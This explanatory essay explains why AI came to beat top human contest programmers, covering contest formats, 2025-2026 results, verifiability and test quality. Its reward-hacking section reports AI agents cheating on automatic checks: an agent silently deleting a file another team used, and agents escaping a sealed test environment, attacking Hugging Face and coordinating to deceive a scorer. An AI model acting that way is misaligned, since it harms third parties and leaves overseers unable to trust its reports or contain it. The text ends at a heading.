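# Why AI surpassed the best humans early in competitive programming and other checkable domains

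## Programming contests and how AI came to win them

Competitive programming is a sport in which entrants write programs that solve set problems within limits on time and memory. An automatic system judges the programs. The sport developed around universities, schools and a few websites, and it has world championships, ratings and celebrities. In July 2026 an AI system from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, beat all the human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, an invitational event for the world's strongest contest programmers. A year earlier a human had won one of those divisions, and OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the other.

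Almost no professional programmers could solve even one problem from an AtCoder final. Yet the AI systems that solve problems at this level still do worse than an ordinary professional at much ordinary work, such as maintaining a large piece of software for months, or finding out what a client actually wants and delivering it. Many people learn to do that work tolerably well in a few years. How difficult a task is for humans is therefore a poor guide to how early AI will surpass them at it. Some other property of contest programming must explain why AI surpassed humans there so early, and the first place to look is how a contest works, down to a single submission.

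### One problem, from statement to verdict

In one invented problem, a shop records its takings for each of *n* days, with a negative entry for any day it lost money. The program must read the entries and print the length of the longest run of consecutive days whose takings add up to exactly zero, or 0 if no such run exists. The problem statement limits *n* to 200,000, each entry to between minus one billion and one billion, and the running time to two seconds. It also gives a sample input, 3, −1, −2, 4, −4, 5, for which the answer is 5 because the first five entries add up to zero.

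Most people who can program could, in a few minutes, write a correct solution that tries every first day with every last day, adds up the entries between them, and keeps the longest run that sums to zero. With 200,000 days, there are about 20 billion such runs. A processor that performs a billion simple steps a second would need about 20 seconds even if each run took only one step. That exceeds the time limit, so the entrant needs a faster algorithm.

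A better approach is to keep a running total. In the sample, the total starts at 0 and is 3, 2, 0, 4, 0 and 5 after each successive day. A run of days adds up to zero exactly when the total is the same just before the run and just after it. So the program can go through the list once, recording when each total first appears and, whenever a total repeats, measuring the distance back to its first appearance. This takes around 200,000 steps, each with one lookup, and finishes in a fraction of a second.

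The entrant now sends the source code to an online judge, the automatic system that runs a submitted program on hidden test cases. The problem's author might have prepared forty of them. Some are tiny, one contains only zeros, another has no run that cancels out, and several contain the full 200,000 days to catch slow programs. One may target a mistake that the sample in the problem statement would not reveal. If a program keeps its totals in 32 bits, a total that reaches 4,294,967,296 wraps around to zero. Four days of one billion followed by a day of 294,967,296 will therefore make that program report a run of five days when the right answer is 0.

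The judge returns a verdict within seconds or minutes. "Accepted" means that the program gave the right output on every test within the limits. Otherwise the entrant sees a short message such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and can try again. Nobody reads the program, so an accepted program earns the same points whether it is elegant or ugly, even if it relies on a hunch that its author could not have proved.

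### The contests and their rules

The shop problem belongs to an algorithm contest, in which problems have exact answers and a solution is right or wrong. The aim of a heuristic contest, according to *THIRD Programming Contest 2026(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 061) Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2026), is to create a better solution to a problem whose optimal solution is hard to find. A typical problem is planning routes for twenty delivery vans with a thousand parcels. Any plan that delivers every parcel is valid, shorter plans score higher, and no one knows the shortest. Entrants usually begin with a mediocre plan and write a program that makes small changes to it many thousands of times, keeping most of the changes that help. Judging is still automatic, but it produces a score instead of a pass or fail.

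The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, is one of four names that recur in accounts of AI at these contests. It began in Bulgaria in 1989, and its 2026 edition in Tashkent drew nearly 400 contestants from over 90 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Contestants work alone for five hours on each of two days and can score up to 600 points. A program that handles only the easier versions of a problem earns part of that problem's points, so final scores vary widely.

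The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students, who compete in teams of three through local and regional rounds to reach the World Finals. ICPC counts more than 70,000 participants from over 3,100 universities. In a regional round such as NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* (2026), teams have five hours to solve as many problems as they can, with no partial credit. Ties go to the team with less penalty time. In the standard format, described in Universal Cup's *Rules*, penalty time is the sum of the times at which the team solved its problems, plus 20 minutes for every rejected submission on those problems. Each team shares one computer, so two members work on paper while the third types.

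Codeforces is a website that holds short contests all year and rates every entrant using a system derived from chess's Elo ratings. If two entrants have ratings *a* and *b*, the first should finish ahead of the second with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). This probability is 1/2 for equal ratings and 10/11 for a lead of 400 points. The site uses these probabilities to calculate each entrant's expected place, then raises the ratings of those who did better and lowers the rest. The grandmaster rank starts at 2,400, and the top ten accounts range from roughly 3,400 to 3,800. Even within that group, the first should beat the tenth about eleven times in twelve. AI companies often quote Codeforces ratings for their models because the ratings allow comparison with hundreds of thousands of people.

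AtCoder, a Japanese contest site with its own ratings, holds the World Tour Finals, which invites twelve people to an algorithm division and twelve to a heuristic division. For the 2026 algorithm final, AtCoder awarded points for top-30 finishes in its hardest regular contests during 2025 and invited the twelve people with the highest totals. The Finals are a harder test than the IOI or the ICPC of whether a machine can beat the best humans alive, because they have no age limit or student requirement. The IOI is limited to school pupils and the ICPC to university students, and many of the strongest competitors left university years ago.

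### What kind of system enters

OpenAI's entrants are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It generates text by choosing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It can write programs the same way because programs are also text.

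Training sets the adjustable numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and code from a very large collection, much of it from the web. At each position in a document, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce −log *p*. This penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Nobody marks the documents as good or bad. After pretraining, the model has learned what many kinds of programs look like, but it will continue a faulty program about as readily as a sound one.

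Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same calculations on a much smaller set of examples that people have chosen for their quality. Each example is a question followed by a good answer, often with the reasoning written out. The model learns to imitate these answers, so its output becomes more like the work of a careful solver than like average web text.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked examples. The model produces a complete attempt at a problem, including its reasoning, which researchers also call a rollout. The attempt then gets a score, based on people's opinions of the answer or on an automatic check such as a contest's judging software. The training software makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, and repeats this over many problems. Because this procedure needs only scores, the model can in principle surpass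 the people whose answers it imitated earlier.

All of the OpenAI systems in the contests below are reasoning models, which have had enough reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length, with false starts and corrections, before they commit to an answer. They do better when they can reason for longer, so a company can raise a model's score after training by paying for longer reasoning or for many attempts at the same problem. The computing power used for this is called test-time compute. A harness is the ordinary software around the model that starts the attempts, runs the code they produce and submits chosen solutions to the judge.

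### What "superhuman" means in a contest

Press reports use "superhuman" for anything from a good rating to a world title. A definition that fits contests is outscoring the best human entrants on the same problems in the same time, even if computing power differs. A medal or a high average on old problems is not enough alone, but unofficial runs can qualify. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an unofficial run by the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 points on the IOI 2026 problems, against 498.27 for the top human.

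How much a result proves depends on the conditions, especially whether the problems are new. Solutions to past contests are all over the web, so a model may have seen them in pretraining, and a perfect score on last year's problems could partly reflect memorization. This worry mostly disappears when the model receives the problems at the same time as the human contestants, though a new problem can still resemble an old one.

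Under the same time limit, an AI can get far more total working time than a human. A person works on one problem at a time, and an ICPC team has three people. A company can start a separate copy of its model on each problem in the first minute, and a thousand copies on the hardest one. The copies' combined running time in a five-hour contest may add up to years.

Contests limit or penalize submissions so that entrants cannot use the judge to learn about the hidden tests. The IOI caps submissions at 50, the ICPC adds a 20-minute penalty for each rejection, and AtCoder's algorithm finals add five minutes. In the discussion under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings (2025), one commenter asked whether an AI could send a million submissions to the ICPC judge, infer facts about the hidden tests from the verdicts, and hard-code the answers. Another replied that this would be very hard because the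 ICPC verdict does not even reveal which test failed, and that the AI systems had made few submissions anyway.

Internet access would let a system search for a published solution or get outside help, which human finalists cannot do. Human contestants do compile and test their programs before submitting them, so letting a model do the same gives it no unfair advantage.

No contest has yet equalised computing power. The definition of "superhuman" deliberately sets no limit on it, because no unit for comparing a person with a data centre, whether energy, money or arithmetic operations, would satisfy everyone. The term therefore describes what a system can achieve in the time allowed, whatever resources it uses.

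### 2025: second, sixth and a perfect score

In 2022, the best-known AI system for competitive programming, AlphaCode from Google's DeepMind laboratory, placed around the middle of the field in Codeforces contests. The first close match between an AI and the world's best programmers came in July 2025, when an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals.

That final gave everybody ten hours for one optimization problem. Entrants could use any language that AtCoder supports and resubmit as often as every five minutes, as heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported. OpenAI's model ran by itself the whole time. It led for most of the contest, fell behind, caught up, and lost the lead for good near the end to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*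 (2025) reports that Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5 percent. The model finished ahead of all the other human finalists.

Dębiak had hardly slept while competing in several events over three days, and at the end he called himself "barely alive". He wrote online that humanity had won "for now". The final had only one problem, and the two entrants were so close that a different problem might have reversed their order. Still, the result shows that the model was already at the level of the finalists in a format where entrants must plan over hours and improve a solution by trial and error.

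It is less clear how specialized the model was. heise called it specially adapted and comparable to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already released, but The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* noted that OpenAI had not revealed which model it used. heise also wrote that all participants worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. The model itself can hardly have run on that hardware, since a large language model needs far more computing power than a contestant's computer has.

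OpenAI next entered the IOI, through an online track for AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reported that OpenAI's system scored high enough for a gold medal but below the best humans, placing behind five of the 330 human participants and ahead of every other AI entrant. It had the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions as the humans. OpenAI's 2024 system had placed at the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal, while the 2025 system reached the 98th. For earlier attempts OpenAI had trained a model for the contest, but in 2025 it used a group of general-purpose models working on the same problems.

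The ICPC World Finals, held in Baku on 4 September 2025, gave teams 300 minutes to solve twelve problems. St. Petersburg State University won with eleven solved, followed by the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University with ten each, according to CPHOF, an archive of contest results. OpenAI's system solved all twelve. It received the problems in the same PDF file as the teams, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reported that the system's submissions went straight to an official ICPC judge.

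In statements collected by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and that the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest. The first submission was correct on every problem except the hardest, which took nine submissions. The models could compile and run their code in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI also said that it had not trained a model or built a harness specifically for the ICPC.

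The system did not win by submitting guesses to the judge, since eleven of its solutions were accepted on the first submission. OpenAI did not say how many candidate solutions the models wrote and discarded before each submission. Ahmed El-Kishky, a research lead at the company, told an interviewer that the system makes many attempts and that a model picks among them (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*). The system had therefore largely weeded out wrong solutions before submitting, whereas a human team would do so through the judge, with a 20-minute penalty for each mistake.

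Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the same event, working remotely under ICPC rules and starting ten minutes after the teams. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that its combined time of 677 minutes would have put it second. A commenter under the Codeforces post counted 17 Gemini submissions for the ten problems, so at most seven were rejected. Even if the 677 minutes exclude penalties for those, adding them gives at most 817, well under Tokyo's 1,116 for the same number of problems. Because two companies with separate models reached the top of the table on the same day, the outcome is less likely to have depended on some arrangement peculiar to OpenAI.

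Contest programmers did raise objections. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) pointed out that neither system technically competed alongside the human teams, although the organisers supervised both. Commenters on Codeforces quoted the ICPC's announcement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and one suspected that OpenAI had given itself a better starting position than Google's. Another attributed the result to an "AI-friendly" flavour in ICPC problems. A participant in the online thread *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* (2025) remarked that OpenAI was one of the event's two top sponsors.

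The point about the environment has some merit, but it concerns the machinery available to OpenAI and doesn't change the problems, the hidden tests or the five-hour limit. By the definition above, solving twelve problems when the best human team solved eleven is a superhuman score, though the margin was the smallest possible and the human competitors were students. There is no 2026 result to compare it with. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave 15 to 20 November 2026 as the date of the next World Finals, but the ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027, while still calling them the 2026 finals.

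### July 2026: both AtCoder finals

OpenAI returned to Tokyo in July 2026 and entered both divisions, starting with the heuristic final. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants had two days to work on one problem. They could not submit between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and they had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each entrant's last valid submission on a larger set of new inputs, so that nobody could gain by tuning a program to the provisional tests.

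The organisers had picked a problem that they expected to suit humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin, whereas in 2025 humans had been ahead when time ran out. Dębiak, the previous year's winner, said that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. He guessed that humans would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, but stressed that this is hard to estimate. Extra days of expert work are a more informative measure than a lead in points, which is hard to interpret by itself because the scale depends on the optimization problem.

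The algorithm final followed the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, with A and B worth 900 points each, C worth 1,500, and D and E worth 2,500 each. Accounts of the final's length vary. Understanding AI gives seven hours, which matches the 420 minutes of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), where anyone could try the same problems. The previous year's algorithm final lasted 300 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025).

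Dębiak followed the match on X, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) drew on his posts. The AI solved problems A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at D and E. No human had solved more than one problem by then. The AI solved D after about three hours and E later, and finished with 8,300 points, the maximum possible. The runner-up, competing as tour1st, had 4,300.

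The runner-up's 4,300 points can only be 900 + 900 + 2,500, and no human solved E, so the runner-up must have solved A, B and D. None of the twelve finalists solved C in seven hours, though the AI had solved it early. D held up the AI for about three hours, but at least one human solved it. El-Kishky had said something similar after the ICPC, that some problems are hard for people and easy for AI, and others the reverse. AI's ability relative to humans evidently varies from problem to problem, even among problems of a single type by a single author.

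The AI's slow success on D and E showed that it could now solve some hard problems by working on them longer. Dębiak observed that it had moved beyond the stage at which it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems take a great deal of thought and very little code, he explained, and these two were unusually hard even by that standard. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that D and E were considerably harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. The system usually finished all the problems from earlier finals within an hour. He estimated that six months earlier it would have failed at most of the 2026 set.

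AtCoder had offered the 600,000-yen Humanity Prevails Award to any finalist who came first and beat the AI, but nobody won it in either division. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the closing ceremony. Understanding AI's reporter thought the event had probably been humans' last realistic chance to win such a contest against the top models.

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in 2025 and 2026, and a sponsor can influence whether a match happens, its format, and its publicity. It is harder to see how sponsorship could have produced the score, because the hidden tests belonged to AtCoder and an automatic judge gave the verdicts. The same problem author, maroonrk, wrote both the open version of the algorithm final and the previous year's set. Anyone can try the problems to judge their difficulty.

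Both matches were also exhibitions, which OpenAI entered by invitation and without qualifying, so it could choose when to compete. It stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when its models would have done badly, and entered when they were ready. The public record of AI at contests therefore probably contains fewer defeats than it would if entry had been compulsory, which can make the trend look stronger than it is. But this selection cannot explain a full score on problems that no one outside AtCoder had seen before that morning.

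OpenAI did not say how much computing power its 2026 system used, which is the largest gap in the record. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness to scale up compute during the contest and no internet access. By contrast, the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose agent beat 804 human participants in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, put its bill at $1,300. Without such a figure for Tokyo, an outsider cannot tell whether the seven hours cost OpenAI about as much as a plane ticket or many thousands of times more. The scores show that the system could solve the problems in the time allowed, but not that it did so efficiently.

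## What makes an answer easy to check

No human finalist in Tokyo solved problem E, but AtCoder's judge could establish within minutes that OpenAI's program had solved it. The judge only had to run the submitted code on a set of test cases, which requires no insight into the problem. Researchers use the word verifier for any procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right, or how good it is. A task's verifiability is how reliably, quickly and cheaply a verifier can check answers to it. The asymmetry of verification is the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one.

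The gap between the work of solving a problem and the work of checking its answer varies widely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives sudoku as a typical case, since solving a puzzle takes many trials but checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits people.

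Wei also mentions Instagram, which took engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see that it works. The site is harder to check than this suggests, because a visitor can see that the photographs load but not whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle ten times the traffic.

### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

Wei argues that the ability to train AI on a task depends on how far the task has five properties:

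- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he thinks the best predictor of whether AI will automate a task is now how far an AI can practise it. His list of conditions is shorter. The task must be resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (the model can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). He compares this with the computers of the 1980s, which took over work such as bookkeeping because people could write down its steps.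 Nobody can write down the steps for solving whatever problem AtCoder will set next, but a judge can score any attempt at it.

The two lists overlap, since "efficient" means much the same as Wei's speed and scale. Applying both lists to five tasks gives roughly the ratings below. The formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step.

| Property | Algorithm contest problem | Heuristic contest problem | Formal proof | Essay | Diet trial |
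|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, by the scoring formula | Yes, if the theorem is stated correctly | No, good readers disagree | Partly, depending on the outcome chosen |
| Fast | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Minutes to hours | Months to years |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers | Poorly, as each diet needs its own volunteers |
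| Low noise | Mostly, depending on the tests | Mostly, though scores vary with the inputs | Yes | No | No, people differ and stray from the diet |
| Continuous reward | No, unless there is partial credit | Yes | No | Weakly, as readers can rank drafts | Yes, for example weight lost |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, volunteers cannot return to their starting state |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Writing is, judging is not | No |
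| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by a stand-in, such as another model's opinion | No |

The properties are clearly not equally important. A diet trial yields a continuous measurement, which an ordinary algorithm problem does not, but it would still be far too slow to use for training. At ten seconds a check, a single computer can check about three million programs in the year it takes to test one diet. A missing continuous reward is also easier to fix than a slow check. No comparable method shortens a diet trial, but Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, so that a model that passes three times in ten scores 0.3.

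### Making a task checkable

Some of these ratings depend on work done beforehand. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the final number doesn't show how it was derived. Kim describes answer keys and test cases as privileged information, which the verifier has and the solver does not. Wei makes the same point about programs. Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests makes it quick.

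In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system of language-model agents that automates most of this preparation for contest problems. One agent writes a generator, a program that produces small, large, random and deliberately awkward inputs. Another writes a validator, which checks that each input obeys the limits in the problem statement, since even a correct program may fail on an illegal input. A known correct solution then runs on the valid inputs to produce the expected outputs.

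Some problems also need a checker because they have more than one right answer. Suppose a problem asks for an order for doing a set of jobs, some of which must come before others. There can be far too many acceptable orders to list, so the checker reads the submitted order and confirms that no job comes before one it depends on.

In the shop problem, the problem setter can also check the fast solution against the slow program that tries every run of days. That program is too slow for the contest, but it is so simple that it is hard to get wrong. The setter can run both programs on thousands of short lists and investigate any disagreement. All this may take days, but afterwards the judge can check any number of submissions with almost no further work. To evaluate their own tests, Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million old submissions on about 200 tests each, more than 300 million program runs,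 using a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

Preparation helps less with other tasks. Wei's example is a request to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones would speed up the check, but someone would still have to look up any name not on it. For the essay, a checker could use a file of established facts to find some errors, but not to judge whether the argument was good.

### Verifier's law as an argument

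Wei draws from all this a "verifier's law", which has a modest part and a bold one. The modest part is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" cannot be meant literally, since neither quantity has a unit, but the claim that the two rise together is clear enough. The bold part is that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The reasoning behind it can be set out in three premises:

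1. If a task has a fast, cheap and accurate verifier, a developer can score an enormous number of a model's attempts at it.
2. Training on those scores makes the model better at the task.
3. The improvement continues until the model solves the task, provided that a solution is possible.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. The second holds only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and training has no basis for favoring one over another.

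The third premise is the weakest. In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Alperen Keles tests it on prime factorization, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking an answer only requires multiplying the proposed factors. But a failed check doesn't show how wrong the answer was, whereas in chess or programming one can compare two attempts and learn from the difference. Keles concludes that a perfect verifier is not enough and that progress must be verifiable too. He goes too far in suggesting that known factoring methods hardly improve on trial and error, since the best are vastly faster. His main point still holds, because a wrong list of factors doesn't help one find the right one.

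An ICPC team whose program fails learns only that it failed, so the verdict on a single contest problem gives no sense of progress either. A large stock of problems, graded from easy to very hard, can provide one, probably because much of what a model learns on one problem carries over to the next. A model that has learned the running-total method on the shop problem can use it on many others, including much harder ones, whereas knowing that 91 is 7 × 13 doesn't help factor a 300-digit number.

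The condition "possible to solve" also makes the bold part hard to refute. If AI never solves some easily checked problem, a defender can always reply that the problem was impossible, or impossible with any realistic amount of computing.

Wei's evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to measure AI. Most have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The sample therefore contains very few tasks that are hard to check, so it cannot show that AI learns those more slowly. Showing that would require comparing progress on both kinds of task, which Karpathy does informally. He thinks AI advances quickly on mathematics, code and puzzles with right answers, while creative and strategic work lags because models must learn it by imitation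 or rely on other skills carrying over.

### Is checking really easier than generating?

A more basic objection is that checking is not generally easier than generating, and that people think it is because they mostly notice the cases where it is. The usual counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly check, for every program, whether it will halt.

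Defenders of the asymmetry reply that this comparison is unfair, because the generator may pick one easy program while the verifier has to handle every possible program. They argue that checking is easy as long as the solver has to supply the evidence. In practice, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it does. Similarly, multiplying two big primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors may be very hard. If whoever made the number also supplies the factors, a computer can quickly confirm the claim.

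The reply is weaker when the solver has a motive to deceive. A program can look harmless and hide a flaw that only its author knows about. The deceiver needs only one such flaw, so the person checking has to rule out all of them. Security researchers can confirm a break-in by repeating it, but no demonstration can show that a system is impossible to break into. In general, it is easy to check that a particular input makes a program fail and hard to check that no input does.

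The objection shows that checking is not always easier than solving, and Wei lists tasks for which it is not. But verifier's law only requires that some tasks have quick and reliable checks, and contest organisers take care to give their problems such checks. An online judge runs a submitted program for two seconds and rejects it if no answer has appeared, so it never has to determine whether the program would eventually halt. It also checks the program on, say, forty inputs instead of proving it right on every legal input.

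### What passing the tests proves

No practical number of passed tests proves a program right, though a single failure proves it wrong if the test is sound. Counting only lists of 200,000 days, the shop problem has about 10 to the power of 1,860,206 legal inputs. The fast solution looks up each running total in a table, and a common kind of table takes one step per lookup unless many totals fall into the same slot. An attacker who knows how the table assigns slots can choose daily takings that put every total in the same one. Each lookup then goes through all the earlier totals, so the program again takes about 20 billion steps. Random lists would practically never expose this weakness.

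Accepting a wrong program in a contest gives one entrant undeserved points, but in training, wrong programs that pass the tests can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 2 percent are correct, which gives 200 correct programs and 9,800 wrong ones. If the tests accept 5 percent of the wrong ones, 490 wrong programs earn the reward alongside the 200 correct ones, and only 29 percent of the rewarded programs are correct. If the tests accept 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, about ten wrong programs earn the reward, and 95 percent of the rewarded programs are correct.

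If a share *p* of attempts is correct, every correct attempt passes, and a share *f* of the wrong ones also passes, the correct share of rewarded attempts is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is 50 percent, 95 percent of rewarded attempts are correct even with the tests that let through 5 percent of wrong programs. This share falls as *p* falls, so weak tests do the most damage on problems the model can barely solve, where developers most want it to improve.

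### How good real tests are

Contest sites mostly keep their tests secret, so developers who want to train on old problems have to make their own. One widely used collection, CodeContests, generated tests by randomly altering existing inputs. When Wang and colleagues ran validators on its 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1 percent were legal inputs. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. Some of these problems had illegal tests, and others had several right answers but no checker to accept them all. A model trained on these problems would rarely be rewarded for a correct solution.

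Wang and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers by reinforcement learning, separately on the old tests and on their improved ones. On a separate benchmark, the better tests raised its success rate from 78.6 to 81.2 percent on medium problems and from 32.9 to 34.0 percent on hard ones. As expected, better tests helped, but the gains are small considering how bad many of the old tests were, so training apparently works despite a good deal of error in the tests.

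Wrong programs that pass the tests are harder to get rid of. In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected more than 30,000 human solutions, both right and wrong, for a benchmark drawn from olympiads and university contests. Agents wrote tests, with people correcting the validators, and these tests rejected 89.9 percent of the wrong solutions. At that rate, with 2 percent of attempts correct as in the example above, only about 17 percent of the rewarded programs would be right. The researchers then recruited 67 experienced contest programmers to write tests targeting the wrong solutions that still passed, and the final set rejected every wrong solution in the collection. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts wrote tests against those same programs. A language model may make mistakes that no human in the collection had made.

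Writing good tests takes a lot of expert work because finding an input that breaks a program is often no easier than solving the original problem, as *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper's system, which searches for such inputs automatically, started from about 6,000 cases in the improved CodeContests+ where the tests and the recorded verdict still disagreed.

The official tests at contest sites are better, but far from perfect. Codeforces lets users try to break one another's accepted programs by submitting inputs, which it calls hacking. *Codehacks* (2025) counts 393,382 successful hacks among about a million attempts. Hackers choose programs that look weak, so this is not an error rate, but it shows that wrong programs often pass the first round of tests. According to *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), UOJ-Bench, a similar collection from the online judge UOJ, has a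 "Hard" set that contains only submissions that passed the standard tests until somebody found an input that broke them.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often AtCoder accepts wrong programs. The researchers took 20,375 accepted human submissions to 106 problems and asked AI coding agents to write new tests, showing them only the problem statement and one correct solution. They counted a submission as wrong only if it failed on an input that had passed a validator. They took the expected output from the agreement of eight accepted solutions and used slow but simple programs to settle disputes. One agent's tests found errors in 589 submissions, or 2.9 percent. Tests from five agents together found errors in 906, or 4.4 percent. That figure is a minimum, because the researchers discarded doubtful cases and did not count programs that were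 merely too slow.

These percentages can't be compared with AetherCode's because the AtCoder figure is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends partly on how good the entrants were. AetherCode's is the share of wrong programs that the tests catch. Xie and colleagues also found that AtCoder's official tests remained the best single set of tests, catching 1,136 wrong submissions that the first agent's tests missed. An "accepted" verdict from AtCoder is therefore strong evidence that a program is right, and the small remaining doubt applies to both human and AI entrants.

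### Reward hacking

A human who gets a wrong program past a judge usually does so by accident. Training a model, however, makes any behaviour that earns the reward more common, whether or not it solves the problem. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model passes the check without doing what the check was meant to measure. A crude example is a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers.

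Reward hacking becomes easier when a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files instead of submitting a single program. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside found that an agent could cheat to some degree on all four of the agent benchmarks it used. Some tasks came with files that included the project's later history, which contained the finished solution. For others, the agent could find a reference solution on the web. Poolside removed the leaked history before running its own tests and found no significant cheating in its results.

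Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the two highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 percent.

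With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1 percent, but its margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, and two Google models are on opposite sides of it, so training on automatic checks evidently does not have to produce a high rate of cheating. However, these rates are for finished models and do not show how often the same models cheated during training, before their developers applied whatever measures they use to discourage it.

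Even OpenAI, which made the best-scoring model, has had trouble with agents trying to deceive automatic scorers. In July 2026, its agents escaped from the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

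A contest judge is much harder to exploit. The submitted program runs on the organisers' machine, where it can normally only read input and print output. To cheat, its author would have to guess what is in the hidden tests despite limits on submissions.

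## How pass-or-fail results train a model

A verdict from an online judge carries very little information. "Wrong answer" doesn't show where the mistake is or suggest a better method. Yet developers have made models much stronger by training them on enormous numbers of such verdicts. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it uses an automatic check to score each attempt.

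### One training step

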